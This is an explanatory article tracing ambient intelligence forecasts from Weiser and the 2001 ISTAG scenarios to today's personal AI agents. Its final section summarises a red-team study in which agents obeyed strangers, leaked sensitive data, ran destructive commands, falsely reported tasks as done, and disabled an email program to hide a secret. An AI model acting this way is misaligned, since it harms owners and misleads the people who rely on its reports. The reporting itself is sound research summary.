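# Ambient intelligence forecasts of the early 2000s and the AI agents that followed

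## What ambient intelligence was and how to judge its forecasts

Ambient intelligence is a vision of everyday surroundings full of small, hidden, networked computers that recognise the people present and respond to them, often without waiting for a command. European companies and officials promoted it from the late 1990s and set 2010 as the year by which ordinary people might live with it. They imagined hotel rooms that adjust to each guest, refrigerators that help with the shopping, and personal software that answers the telephone in its owner's voice. A good deal of this now exists, though often in different devices or controlled by different people or companies than they pictured. AI agents, programs that take actions for a person as well as answer questions, now do some of the work they expected rooms and appliances to do.

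### Weiser and Philips

Ambient intelligence descends from an earlier American idea, "ubiquitous computing". Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, coined the term in 1988 for the use of many computers, built into everyday things, that people stop noticing. In *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), he compared computers with writing and electric motors. Writing covers street signs and sweet wrappers, and people can read it without concentrating. Factories once ran dozens or hundreds of machines off a single engine, but by 1991 a typical car contained 22 electric motors, and its driver had no reason to think about any of them. Weiser expected computers to become just as easy to ignore, and ubiquitous computing to become the dominant form of computer use over the next 20 years, or by about 2011.

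His laboratory had already built prototypes in three sizes: "tabs" about an inch across, "pads" the size of a sheet of paper, and "boards" the size of a blackboard. The aim was to have hundreds of computers in every room. Some of the tabs were badges that broadcast the wearer's identity by infrared. With these badges, doors opened only to the right wearers, telephone calls were forwarded to people wherever they were in the building, and diaries were filled in automatically, on the assumption that several people spending time in one room were probably having a meeting. Weiser concluded that "no revolution in artificial intelligence is needed", because a computer that could detect which room it was in could already adapt its behaviour.

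In the field's founding article, he also warned that hundreds of networked sensors per room could support a worse tyranny than any before, and that a single rogue tab might record everything that happened near it. His remedy was encryption, provided that designers put it in from the start.

Philips, the Dutch electronics company, wanted technology to be more intelligent than Weiser did. Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon, in *The AMI innovation narrative*, trace the name "ambient intelligence" to a presentation that Zelkha and Epstein gave at Philips in June 1998. A working draft of a Philips keynote from the same month, *Script for Digital Living Room Conference Keynote* (1998), contrasts the office, where people lean forward and concentrate, with the living room, where they lean back. It uses video recorders as a cautionary example, because owners had to program them and many people left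 a need unmet rather than do that kind of work. The draft proposes that the technology of the future home be embedded (many invisible devices), personalised (the devices recognise you), adaptive (they change in response to you) and anticipatory (they satisfy your desires, as far as possible, without your having to think about it).

Anticipation is the trait that matters most for what came later. Weiser's rooms reacted to where people were. Philips wanted what engineers came to call a proactive system, one that acts on what it infers a person wants. The same draft reports contrary evidence from a test. Philips researchers had built a television that could hold a conversation, but the people who tried it preferred to give short orders, and several said they wanted to command it like a dog.

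The field never quite settled on a name. Punie (2003), in *A social and technological view of Ambient Intelligence in Everyday Life*, counted eight terms, including pervasive, sentient and wearable computing, and noted that Europeans tended to say "ambient intelligence" where Americans said "ubiquitous computing". The most useful distinction between those two comes from the philosopher Philip Brey. Brey (2006), in *Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence*, described ambient intelligence as ubiquitous computing plus interfaces that can build a profile of a person's habits and preferences and adapt to the person's situation.

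### The ISTAG report

The vision became European policy through ISTAG, the Information Society Technologies Advisory Group, which advised the European Commission on research. ISTAG adopted the idea in 1999 and in May 2000 commissioned a set of scenarios, short stories about a possible future meant to expose choices. The Institute for Prospective Technological Studies, a Commission research institute in Seville, developed them with 35 experts from across Europe. The resulting report, *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues, 2001), appeared in February 2001. ISTAG's chairman came from the Italian industrial group Finmeccanica, and the chairman of the working group on scenarios came from Philips.

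The scenarios were meant to focus discussion of what the Commission should fund under its Sixth Framework Programme, the research budget it was preparing for the years around 2002 to 2006. They succeeded, and Erkki Liikanen, the commissioner responsible, told researchers in *Ambient Intelligence in future EU Research Efforts* (2001) that the programme would follow this vision. Brey puts the funding for it at 3.7 billion euros. *Scenarios for the future set to stimulate interest in FP6*, an article from CORDIS, the Commission's research news service, gives 3.6 billion and calls it the largest allocation in the programme.

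The 3.7 billion euros covered the whole information-technology part of the programme, not just smart homes. The official description, CORDIS's *Information Society Technologies*, includes optical networks, chip manufacture, electronic government and the preservation of cultural heritage. Ambient intelligence was the theme for all of this work.

The four scenarios differ in whether they serve efficiency or sociability, and individuals or a community.

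- **Maria**, a business traveller, passes through an airport, a city and a hotel with one device on her wrist that deals with the systems around her.
- **Dimitrios**, an office worker, wears a "Digital Me" that learns from his behaviour and handles calls and messages for him.
- **Carmen** arranges a shared car, her shopping and its delivery through a city-wide network of sensors and payment systems.
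- **Annette and Solomon** belong to a local study group in which the room itself greets the learners, plans their day and negotiates their homework.

Ducatel and colleagues expected the scenarios to become possible in roughly that order. Maria's needed only extensions of existing products. Carmen's needed large public infrastructure and a change in public habits, and the study group's needed the technical and social advances that looked furthest away.

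The experts derived five technical requirements from the stories. The first was very unobtrusive hardware, including chips that draw almost no power or generate their own. The second was a seamless communications network, so that a device could switch between fixed and mobile connections without its owner noticing. The third was what they called dynamic and massively distributed device networks, in which countless devices from different makers could join up for a single task and then separate. The fourth was interfaces that feel natural, through speech and gesture, and the fifth was dependability and security.

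On the report's twenty-fifth anniversary, the British technologist Terence Eden went through its scenarios line by line in *How close are we to a vision for 2010?* (Eden, 2026). He thought the five requirements were exactly right and found most of them at least partly met. The exception was the third, because devices still do not combine freely. He wrote that this is because a few dominant companies want everything to pass through their own systems. Ducatel and colleagues had marked the issue as a breaking point, and their experts thought common platforms would have to emerge around 2003 or 2004, either as open standards or through deals between suppliers.

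The experts were just as interested in whether people would accept the technology. They wrote that it should facilitate human contact, serve community and culture, build knowledge and skills, inspire trust, be sustainable in the long term, and stay under the control of ordinary people, with an off-switch within reach. They also admitted that the business case was "not yet self-evident". One of their five bullet points on how to pay for the technology described services that are free to users because advertisers pay for the users' attention.

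### The critics

Most critics of ambient intelligence also worked on it. At ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university, computer scientists who built smart objects also wrote about what such objects might do to society. In *Disappearing Computers Everywhere*, Bohn, Coroamă and colleagues, among them Marc Langheinrich and Friedemann Mattern, began by admitting that the effects of putting computers into everything are hard to predict. In a companion paper, *Living in a Smart Environment*, Langheinrich, Coroamă and colleagues recommended scenarios as a good way to weigh a technology's benefits against its dangers. Some of their concerns were economic. Brey cites their example of a car that reports its owner's driving style to the insurer, which then adjusts the premium.

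Brey thought ambient intelligence could either increase or reduce people's freedom. Its supporters promised people more control over their surroundings by handing control to machines. But a smart object might infer its user's wishes incorrectly, or impose an action the user didn't want. It might also carry a profile that served a third party's interests as well as the user's. Sarah Spiekermann and Frank Pallas, writing in Germany at about the same time, used the term "technology paternalism" for the related danger that machines would enforce what is supposedly good for people, who would be unable to overrule them.

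The largest critical effort was SWAMI (Safeguards in a World of Ambient Intelligence), an 18-month project of five research organisations that began in February 2005. It first examined what the field was doing about privacy. *The dark side of ambient intelligence* (Wright, 2005) reported that most projects ignored privacy, security and related issues, and that perhaps a quarter of those in Europe took them into account to some degree. SWAMI then wrote four "dark scenarios" which, according to the project record on CORDIS, aimed to expose risks in technologies and services that would be largely invisible to the public. The scenarios, later published as the book chapter *Dark scenarios* (Ahonen, Alahuhta and colleagues, 2008), deal with threats to privacy, identity, trust, security and inclusion.

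SWAMI was funded by the same Framework Programme that promoted ambient intelligence, and one of its five partners was the Seville institute that had compiled the optimistic scenarios. Emile Aarts, vice president of research at Philips, called the SWAMI book "mandatory reading" for the field in an endorsement that Nanowerk (2008) printed. Because the critics were close to the promoters, they knew the technology and wrote about it in useful detail, but they also tended to accept that it would arrive more or less as described. Punie was more sceptical, pointing out that promoters of household machinery in the early twentieth century, and later of smart homes, had also promised to transform daily life for the better.

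### What AI agents add

In *Slow Food, Slow Growth….Slow Ict.The Environmental Intelligence Perspective*, Burgelman (2009), one of the report's compilers, named two remaining bottlenecks: electrical power for all the devices and proactive software able to anticipate what people do. Burgelman thought the software was the more serious problem. Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon were harsher, concluding that the original promise of intelligence had largely failed, partly because nobody had clearly defined "intelligence".

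The voice assistants of the 2010s, such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, filled only a little of that gap. They matched a spoken request to one of a limited set of functions, such as setting a timer or playing a song. Eden remarks that voice commands usually work only for people who know the correct wording. An AI agent, usually built on a language model, starts from a goal in ordinary words, and programmers don't need to have foreseen the request. It breaks the goal into steps and carries them out with other software, reading web pages and messages, filling in forms, checking the results and trying another way when a step fails. Because an agent can work through its owner's accounts, it can send a message or spend money by mistake, and the material it reads may come from strangers. An agent that waits to be asked still falls short of what Philips described in 1998, but one that starts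 work on its own guess about what its owner wants is very close to it.

### Four questions

A bare verdict of "right" or "wrong" loses most of what is interesting in these forecasts. Four questions recover more of it.

*Did the capability arrive, and when?* A capability has arrived when ordinary people can use it in a product or service. Weiser's colleagues had doors that recognised people in 1991, but a laboratory demonstration like that proves little. The date matters because Weiser and ISTAG both gave one, and a capability that came 15 years late entered a different world from the one its forecasters had in mind.

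A forecast can be right about what computers will do but wrong about which device will do it or who will control it. Weiser thought of pads as scrap paper, to pick up anywhere and leave behind, and wrote that a pad people had to carry from place to place would be a failure. People now carry phones and tablets everywhere, and these devices do much of what he wanted computers to do. Maria's city government runs the system that guides her through traffic, whereas Eden notes that private companies provide this service today, with the help of positioning satellites. The driver gets the same directions, but a company rather than the city gets the record of the journey.

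*Did the feared harm occur, and on what scale?* Most of the warnings are that something could happen, which a single incident is enough to confirm. The useful evidence is therefore how many people were harmed, how often, and how badly.

*Was the proposed safeguard built?* A safeguard can exist in a law, in a product's settings or in what people do, and it often exists in only one or two of these. For example, a product can have an off-switch that meets a checklist requirement but protects no one because users can't find it.

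### The limits of keeping score

Ducatel and colleagues wrote that their ISTAG scenarios "describe plausible futures, but are not predictions", and that readers should not take them as goals either. But the same report gave time horizons for technologies to reach the market around 2010, and its readers treated it as a forecast. The CORDIS article repeats the warning against misreading the scenarios, then quotes a British adviser on research funding who hoped that companies would help the report's predictions "become a reality". Liikanen said that the world of ambient intelligence would emerge "gradually but surely". A fair assessment would therefore score the capabilities that Ducatel and colleagues said the scenarios required, not whether the plots came true.

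Vague forecasts are harder to judge. Burgelman wrote in the same article that people still did not live in intelligent environments that help them proactively, and that the technological vision and scenarios had been "on the mark". Both claims are defensible because "ambient intelligence" can mean a house that runs itself or a phone that recommends a restaurant. He also wrote that ten years earlier nobody had heard of Web 2.0, the wave of sites such as YouTube and Wikipedia whose users supply the content. Yet the 2001 report, which he helped to compile, lists among its business models very large communities of users who provide information as a gift. A generous reader could count that as a hit, but it is probably better to side with Burgelman, because a line in a list that changed nobody's plans shows little foresight. Specific details, such as a device on the wrist or a call answered in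 a copied voice, are much safer to score. Hindsight still biases the choice of cases, because anyone choosing them in 2026 will be drawn to the ones that recent events have made interesting. A high hit rate among those cases is therefore weak evidence of how good the forecasters were in general.

Warnings such as SWAMI's dark scenarios are harder to judge because they are meant to prompt someone to prevent the harm they describe. If the harm doesn't occur, the warning may have worked, or it may have been wrong from the start. Together, the answers to three of the four questions help narrow down which is true.

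| Capability arrived? | Harm occurred? | Safeguard built? | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Either | The warning is untested |
| Yes | Yes | No | The warning was right and went unheeded |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The warning was right and the safeguard was too weak or too late |
| Yes | No | No | The warning was wrong, or is still early |
| Yes | No | Yes | The safeguard may have worked, or may have been unnecessary |

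The last row is the hardest to judge because it requires a comparison with a country, product or period that had the capability but lacked the safeguard, and such comparisons are rare.

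## Maria's journey: intelligence in the surroundings

Maria, the business traveller of the first ISTAG scenario, lands in an unnamed Far Eastern country with only hand luggage. Less than a decade earlier she would have brought a laptop, a mobile phone, an electronic organiser and sometimes a projector. Now she wears a single personal communicator, or "P-Com", on her wrist. It handles the identity checks as she walks through immigration without stopping.

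Her rental car opens as she approaches and starts at the press of a button. She still has to drive, but the city's guidance system directs her through traffic that used to be terrible. The city restricts access to its centre, but Maria can enter because she has a space in her hotel's car park. Her personal agent has agreed the price of entry with the agents of the hotel and car-rental chains. When the scheme began, privileges for rich foreigners caused such an argument that the government had to promise the toll income to public transport. On the way, Maria's teenage daughter calls through the car's audio system because the system at home shows that her mother can talk.

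The first person Maria deals with is the porter who meets her in the hotel garage. Her room sets the temperature and lighting she likes and offers her a choice of music and films on a video wall. She runs a bath by voice command, then watches the news from home on the wall with her daughter. A specialised agent adapts her sales presentation to local taste in colours and language. She keeps the slides on her company's server in Europe and, for the talk, calls up a copy that becomes unreadable a minute and a half after she finishes. During the meeting she blocks everything except emergency messages. Afterwards her heart monitor advises rest, and she pours herself a large gin and tonic.

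Ducatel and colleagues found Maria rather isolated and thought she seemed to live "in a pressure cooker", and they did not present her life as ideal.

### The design behind the story

An annex describes the two parts of the P-Com. One is a tiny, software-controlled radio that can use whichever network is available. The other is the "key of keys", an identifier descended from a mobile phone's SIM card, which would open doors and give access to Maria's money, health records and work files. Because it opens so much, Ducatel and colleagues wanted to tie it to her body, through biometrics or an implanted chip, and the radio would stop working if anyone separated the two. She speaks to the P-Com because a keyboard would make it too big. It does little computing itself and relies on the network for processing power. For her presentation, it also uses the hotel's projector and keyboard.

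Maria's agents, or "perservs", learn her preferences during an initiation period and then negotiate continually with the agents of shops, hotels and rental companies. She leases them from a "multi-service vendor", a company similar to a credit-card organisation or loyalty scheme, which sells her a package of services that work together. The experts noted that she may find it very hard to leave the vendor, because the perservs exist in its network and she comes to depend on them.

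This was not expected to work everywhere by 2010. Airports, hotels, offices and cars, most of them privately owned, would have intelligent surroundings, but the areas between them might have only basic mobile-phone coverage. According to the annex, Maria usually has to carry several devices after all, because she can't be sure what the next place will support. She is sometimes glad to be in a dead zone, and she sometimes switches the P-Com off herself.

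The experts also said that serious security breaches, identity theft, or failures of the key that locked people out of their services could stop the scheme. People who refused a digital identity might have fewer and fewer choices, since companies would not want to pay for another way to access their services.

### Maria's trip in 2026

Eden's comparison, published in February 2026, goes through the trip item by item. The last column of the table adds where the intelligence is located today.

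| Maria's trip | Eden's verdict | Where the intelligence sits |
|---|---|---|
| One wrist device replaces the rest | Nearly, but it is the phone | Phone |
| Walks through immigration | Not yet; travellers hold a passport on a reader | Passport chip and gate |
| Car opens and starts without a key | Yes, often through an app | Phone and car |
| Guidance through traffic | Yes, from private companies | Phone, cloud and satellites |
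| Agent bargains for road access | "Not even close" | Nowhere |
| Daughter's call reaches the car | Yes | Phone |
| Room takes on her preferences | No | Her phone holds the music and films |
| Voice control of lights and bath | Possible, but people mostly avoid it in hotels | Smart speaker and cloud |
| Agent adapts the presentation | Yes, with templates and language models | Cloud |
| Secure slides with limited access | Yes, if people bother | Cloud |
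| Only urgent messages get through | Yes | Phone |
| Heart monitor advises rest | Yes | Wristband |

In each of the three clear failures, whoever controls a border, a road or a building would have to recognise a stranger's device and act on its requests. The car rental company avoids this problem by putting its own app on the customer's phone. Hotels could do the same, but Eden doubts that guests want it, since their phones already hold their music and films and nobody needs to send private data to a hotel. That is a good answer for entertainment, but it doesn't cover the temperature or the lighting, which a phone can't supply by itself.

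The experts correctly predicted the obstacle on immigration. Ducatel and colleagues thought that confidence between governments, which would probably require complex treaties, was perhaps the hardest social and political issue in the scenario. Eden found that digital identity had not got beyond a few experiments because countries had not reached a consensus.

AI changes more in ten months than treaties or hotel wiring do, so his verdict on personal agents has aged most. By December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They can easily compare hotels and rental cars and propose a package. But however capable Maria's own agent is, her bargain also requires the hotel and the rental company to have agents with authority to commit to a price, and the city to be willing to sell access to its streets through those agents.

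Across all four scenarios, Eden counted satellite navigation, ride-hailing, translated video calls, delivery lockers, digital keys and copied voices among the successes. He counted public video telephones and centrally controlled cars among the failures. He judged that AI was still nowhere near providing a seamless experience.

### Why the phone won

Ducatel and colleagues came close to explaining this outcome in advance. They wrote that the spread of Maria's services would depend partly on how often people replaced devices and buildings. People replace a phone every few years, whereas a hotel may stand for decades. The experts hoped that an economy based on leasing would speed up the spread by getting people to change their cars and household appliances more often. They also thought that companies from different industries would need to form investment consortia to embed sensors in building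 materials. But they couldn't find a convincing way to earn money from the very fast networks that the scenarios assumed.

The phone avoided most of these difficulties. Its buyer paid for the microphone, camera, screen and sensors, and carried them from place to place. The expectation that a small device would borrow its processing power proved correct, as large data centres now do much of the processing. Determined governments did build some intelligence into streets. Singapore has charged drivers electronically to enter its business district since 1998, before the Maria scenario was written. Singapore is an exception, though, and its small size and wealth made such a system easier to introduce.

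A common platform could come from open standards or from deals between suppliers. The experts thought deals had worked best in Europe, whereas American-led groups had done better by making their own technology dominant. They also imagined that a shared language for agents, launched in 2004, would set off a stock-market boom, which the United States would capture because it led in agent technology and had more risk capital. The boom in agents arrived roughly 20 years later than they imagined, and no such language caused it, but the strongest models behind today's agents do come from American companies.

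Eden concludes that most of the scenarios would be possible now if governments and companies had adopted enough open standards. His own list suggests that the problem is narrower, because several of his successes rely on shared standards, such as those for Bluetooth, USB-C and passport chips. Public programmes also put up the positioning satellites. The accounts, apps and operating systems that determine who may ask a device to do something are closed. Eden also wants more public investment in long-term research. That may well be necessary, but Europe's Sixth Framework Programme spent heavily on this vision and did not get a common platform for it.

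### Annette and Solomon

The scenario the experts placed furthest in the future is set in a room like a hotel foyer, where a group aged from 10 to 75 studies the environment. The room's system, the "ambient", asks Annette about the assignment she sent in last night. She isn't sure of her climate model, so it suggests that she spend part of the day finding the fault, and asks her to present her work to the others. It controls the sound so that nobody else hears this conversation. The ambient asks Solomon, who is new, to name another ambient that knows him, then asks his permission to obtain his record. A human mentor, who need not know much about the subject, helps settle each plan and goes where he and the ambient agree he is most useful.

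Current AI tutors do Annette's part rather well. A language model can question Maria about the assignment, look for the error, write a simulation to test it and set her more work. Eden thought in February 2026 that a demonstration of the whole scene would still "wow people", because nobody had built such abilities into a system complex enough to run it. He found no trusted system that could vouch for Solomon, and automatic scheduling did little more than suggest meeting times. Agents have since become better at long tasks, which should help with planning the day. The larger difference is that a typical AI tutor works with one student at a screen, whereas Ducatel and colleagues treated learning as a social process, in which students produce material for one another and the group builds up a shared memory. Their learning space also closes at night so that people can rest.

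### Did ambient intelligence arrive?

Researchers began to explain the gap before 2010. Rogers (2006), in *Moving on from Weiser's Vision of Calm Computing*, argued that the main obstacle was that people vary enormously in what they do and in why, when and how they do it. Studies of groups as different as people with Alzheimer's disease and high-powered professionals had shown that daily life was far subtler than the theories behind the software. Simple systems could offer useful reminders at the right moment, but Rogers expected systems that inferred moods and intentions to succeed only in highly constrained settings.

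Rogers's example was BlueEyes, an IBM project to build computers that could "see" and "feel" as people do. One of the achievements listed on its website was a television that turned on when someone made eye contact with it. A person who looked up from a book and stared into space would turn it on too. People forgive one another for such misreadings, but Rogers thought they would be less patient with a machine that made them more often. She also asked whether people would lose the ability to plan and remember if their surroundings did both for them. She proposed giving up the pursuit of proactive computing and designing technology that helps "proactive people" do things themselves.

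Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon saw a similar problem when they visited Philips's laboratories. A prototype shop window tracked a shopper's gaze and displayed the shoes she was looking at. Shoppers had found an earlier, larger projection uncomfortable. Shoppers also often come in pairs, and the window could not detect whose gaze it should follow. These problems don't arise in the ISTAG scenarios, because the characters always know what they want and the technology never gets in their way. Maria's room can't be set to the wrong temperature, for example, because the story never says that she is ill or has changed her mind.

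José, Rodrigues and Otero (2010) saw the vision itself as part of the problem. It had set the field's agenda for ten years, and they argued that it should no longer be the main driver of research. In a passage quoted by Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon, they complained that researchers were still building systems, often from scratch, to act out the scenarios, when by then they should have been accumulating principles and solved problems. They wanted researchers to look for other ways to deliver the essence of the vision, even if that meant abandoning established approaches. Burgelman regretted that the vision had been too individualist and had missed how much users would create together. That criticism seems a little harsh, since the report behind the vision devoted half its scenarios to communities.

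Other researchers thought that much of the predicted future had already arrived, but in a different form from the one people were looking for. Dourish and Bell, in *Divining a Digital Future*, point to the millions who use internet phones, satellite navigation and wireless networks, and call this some form of the original vision. Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon cite Dourish and Bell's argument that a completely seamless infrastructure is a myth. If so, Maria's deserts are permanent. Markopoulos (2016) went further and argued that people already live, to a large extent, in an era of ambient intelligence, although "true intelligence" remains elusive. Even Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon, who are much harsher about the failed promise of intelligence, accept that a smartphone does more or less what Maria needs.

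These two readings are partly compatible. Judging by what a traveller can do favours Markopoulos, as the table above shows, while judging by what the surroundings correctly infer favours Rogers. The fairest test is probably the one Ducatel and colleagues gave. They located the ambient intelligence in the fact that Maria "does not have to negotiate each step of her trip" and yet remains in control. Most of the parts now exist, but a traveller in 2026 still has to coordinate them, often opening one app for the car and another for the hotel, and holding a passport on a reader in between.

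### Language models in rooms and devices

Language-model agents are good at joining things up, and researchers have begun to bring them into the field. *Towards Pervasive Distributed Agentic Generative AI* (Molinari and Ciravegna, 2025) surveys this work and describes a typical agent as having four modules. A profile tells the language model what role to play, and a memory stores information between sessions because the model itself retains nothing. The other two modules handle planning and action. Some agents start tasks on their own, and one design for these stores past events and uses them to predict what the person will want done next, which is very close to what the perservs were for.

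Such an agent may need less standardisation than Maria's did. It can read ordinary language, web pages and images, so it might work out a hotel's controls without a special language for agents. It would still need the hotel's permission to use them. The old worry about lock-in also applies, because the agent stores information about its owner in its memory module, and a company that keeps this memory on its own servers is in much the same position as Maria's multi-service vendor.

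Where the model runs therefore matters a good deal. Molinari and Ciravegna describe agents that run on small local devices, or share the work among several, and list energy, privacy and system design among the unsolved problems. In *Toward Agentic Environments*, Pospieszny and Brodowicz (2025) put local operation at the centre of their proposal for homes, workplaces and cities in which several agents cooperate. The agents would use language models small enough for a phone or laptop, so less personal data would go to the cloud. In their comparison, ambient intelligence responds to people with as little explicit interaction as possible, whereas an agentic environment also talks with them and offers help across different parts of their lives. An agent could then ask Maria what she wants when her wishes are unclear, an option the designers of BlueEyes's television hardly had.

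The evidence for agentic environments is still thin. Pospieszny and Brodowicz held a focus group with experts from companies including Google and EPAM, the software firm where Pospieszny works, and interviewed 20 specialists, among them AI researchers, developers and industry leaders. They did not build anything or test the idea on people who would have to live with it. Philips interviewed such people in the early 2000s, and they wanted the home of the future to be like the home of today, according to a passage that Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon quote.

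## Dimitrios and the agent that answers for him

Dimitrios, the central character of the second ISTAG scenario, is 32 and works for a large food company. At four in the afternoon he is drinking coffee in the office cafeteria with his boss and some colleagues, and he doesn't want many interruptions. The "Digital Me", or D-Me, in his clothes deals with the calls and messages that keep arriving. It responds to his voice and makes some decisions for him, and it is the closest thing in the ISTAG report to a personal AI agent.

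The D-Me answers several unimportant callers formally, in their own languages and in a copy of Dimitrios's voice, accent included. Then his wife rings. The device compares her voice, subject and emotional tone with what it can detect around him, such as his location and nearby conversation. Speaking as Dimitrios, it explains his situation and tries to put her off until later. It then reclassifies the call as pressing and alerts him with a prearranged ringtone, and he picks up on one of the cafeteria's public screens. She is calling about their nine-year-old son's homework, which is to describe everyday life in Egypt. Dimitrios hands the problem to the D-Me, and ten minutes later the boy is on a video call, with live translation, to an Egyptian girl his age.

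While stalling his wife, the D-Me receives a message from a stranger's D-Me. An elderly man in a nearby metro station has left home without his medicine and wants to know where he could get something similar. Dimitrios takes the same drug. His D-Me withholds his identity because of his privacy settings, and it doesn't offer his help because he is busy. It sends the old man's device a list of the nearest pharmacies, some alternative drugs, and contacts for a self-help group and for medical emergencies. That device will select what the man needs to hear.

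### The troubles in the script

Ducatel and colleagues printed a short version of this story at the front of their report and a longer one in an annex, where Dimitrios's life looks less comfortable. He programmed part of the D-Me himself and found it a great personal experience to set down who he was and how he saw his relationships. He meant to update these settings occasionally but never did. The device has collected two years of data about him, but his provider lost some of it in a server crash, which he tries to ignore.

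Dimitrios's wife hates the D-Me, and they have quarrelled about it from the beginning. She suspects him of living parallel lives and would much rather speak to him straight away. Her suspicion is plausible, since the experts expected that people might wear several D-Mes, each presenting a different identity, and that some would use them for crime.

Dimitrios can control what the D-Me reveals by setting three privacy levels for his personal data, matched to three closed groups of contacts. In effect, he groups his contacts by how close they are to him.

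The experts thought the D-Me would be commercially viable only if people shared personal information freely and companies could profit by trading that information, automating purchases and matching people with one another. Companies might give the devices away, especially to young people, as mobile operators had done with phones. The experts left open whether the European market would accept such a service. They also sketched a counter-scenario in which people worry about the safety of "offering one's life on a network", and wondered in a margin note whether an open-source D-Me might appear instead.

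In the story, the D-Me has to recognise speech and speakers in ordinary surroundings, which the report's compilers did not expect to be possible by 2010. They thought background noise, differences between voices and poor models of spoken language would prevent it, and suggested that owners might enter the first data with a keyboard. Decisions were also difficult, because software in 2001 could choose an action by comparing a situation with stored cases, but the D-Me had to negotiate, infer and learn across many parts of a person's life. The annex predicts that if developers managed this, there would be a move "from object to quasi-subject", meaning a machine that acts on its own and has an adequate notion of its owner, "as designed by him". That condition doesn't fit Dimitrios very well, since he stopped designing his D-Me soon after he got it.

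### From Duplex to dots

Software could speak for people on the telephone well before it had much information about them. In May 2018 Google played recordings of its Duplex system calling a hair salon and a restaurant to make bookings, saying "um" and "mm-hmm" like a human caller. Later that year Google's Pixel phones began to screen incoming calls. An assistant with a standard voice asks callers who they are and what they want, and the owner reads a transcript before deciding whether to pick up. Apple added a similar feature to the iPhone in 2025.

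Copied voices became widely available around 2023, when software could imitate a speaker from a few seconds of recording. That year Samsung let Korean-speaking customers answer calls by typing words that were then spoken in a copy of their own voice. In August 2025 Google introduced phones that translate calls live and speak the translation in something close to the caller's own voice. Everything callers hear in the D-Me story was therefore available by 2025, though in separate products. Eden said of the conversation with the wife, "She's going to leave him." He thought in February 2026 that most people would still prefer to send a quick text or a voice note.

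The software that decides what to say took longer. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) announced an agent with its own computer that could look through a calendar and prepare a briefing on the day's meetings. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, OpenAI executive Simo conceded that most agents still had to be told what to do. Simo wanted assistants that understand a person's goals and start work unprompted, as a good human assistant does.

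OpenClaw, an open-source agent that appeared in November 2025, came nearer to this. It runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had more than 370,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, by August 2026. Stars work like bookmarks, so they show interest rather than regular use. According to *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), OpenClaw stores what it knows about its owner in text files and, by default, wakes every 30 minutes to go through a checklist. An OpenClaw agent on a personal computer can also reach all the files, passwords and services there unless its owner restricts it.

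Large companies followed in the autumn of 2026. SpaceX and Meta had launched personal agents for multi-step tasks, according to The Information's *OpenAI Develops Features to Counter Grok Bot, Mulls Response to Meta’s Muse*, and OpenAI responded on 29 September with "dots". Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that a dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and asks for approval before sensitive actions. It keeps working between conversations. OpenAI advertises dots for tasks such as scheduling meetings and arranging travel, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

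OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) show two large differences between dots and the D-Me. Individual subscribers pay for a dot through a Pro plan, the most expensive of which costs $500 a month, so the companies have not simply given agents away in exchange for data. The other difference is whom the agent talks to. Since late October some American subscribers have been able to text with their dots, but a dot can exchange texts only with its owner, so Dimitrios's wife could not reach it this way. At launch OpenAI also withheld dots from Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which cover most of Europe, where the Dimitrios scenario was written.

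### How far people can rely on them

Technology companies have promised personal assistants for decades. *Can Someone Finally Architect Personal Assistant AI?* (Siegler, 2026) lists failures going back to an Apple concept video from the 1980s, and argues that such products could manage a demonstration or two before breaking down. Six weeks later, in *The AI Assistant Wars* (2026), Siegler saw a "full-on war" among companies and thought agents that start work by themselves might succeed, because people facing an empty text box often don't know what to ask for. By then the early enthusiasm for OpenClaw had faded. Its phone apps had come out in June to poor first reviews (Hale, 2026, *OpenClaw reveals iOS and Android mobile apps at last*). By September its developers had released a second version that changed installation, memory and security (InfoQ, 2026, *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified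 Setup and Collaborative Agents*).

The largest record of everyday use is a collection by Ma and colleagues of 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw between late January and late April 2026. A language model picked out the first-person accounts and labelled what mattered to each writer and whether the writer got it, which left 73,093 posts for analysis. Of the posts about how well the agent did its tasks, 67.7% described a need that it met. The share was 34.7% for posts about the resources it used and 10.7% for posts about exposure to risk. The last figure is low partly because people seldom write about a risk to praise it. Reddit users who install an agent themselves are also unusual. Even so, Ma and colleagues found in several other ways that owners were mostly happy with what the agent delivered and mostly unhappy with the work of supervising it, which Dimitrios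 never does.

Shapira and colleagues gave OpenClaw agents their own email accounts and invited twenty AI researchers to test them for two weeks in early 2026, with permission to attack. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not. One agent, trying to protect a secret, had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking whether the secret was gone. Shapira and colleagues present these as examples of what can happen and do not estimate how often it does.

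They also noticed that the agents hardly ever used their freedom to act unprompted, which the D-Me story doesn't prepare a reader for. The agents kept asking for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told them to work alone. Faulty scheduling software explained part of this, but the habit continued after an update. The study places these agents at L2 on a six-level autonomy scale that starts at L0. An agent at this level can carry out well-defined tasks but can't reliably detect that a task is beyond it and hand over to a person. By that standard, whatever the agents knew about their owners, they fell short of a quasi-subject because they lacked an adequate notion of themselves.

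Some failures were more mundane. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a test of agents in realistic office and household tasks, found missing, incomplete or misdirected entries in calendars, notes, reminders or email in 95.4% of failed runs. The agents often produced sensible drafts but did not update the calendar. In *ClawBench* (2026), which used everyday online tasks, six of eight models failed many runs because they reached the final confirmation step but did not complete it. A D-Me with these faults could promise Dimitrios's wife a call at five but not set the reminder.

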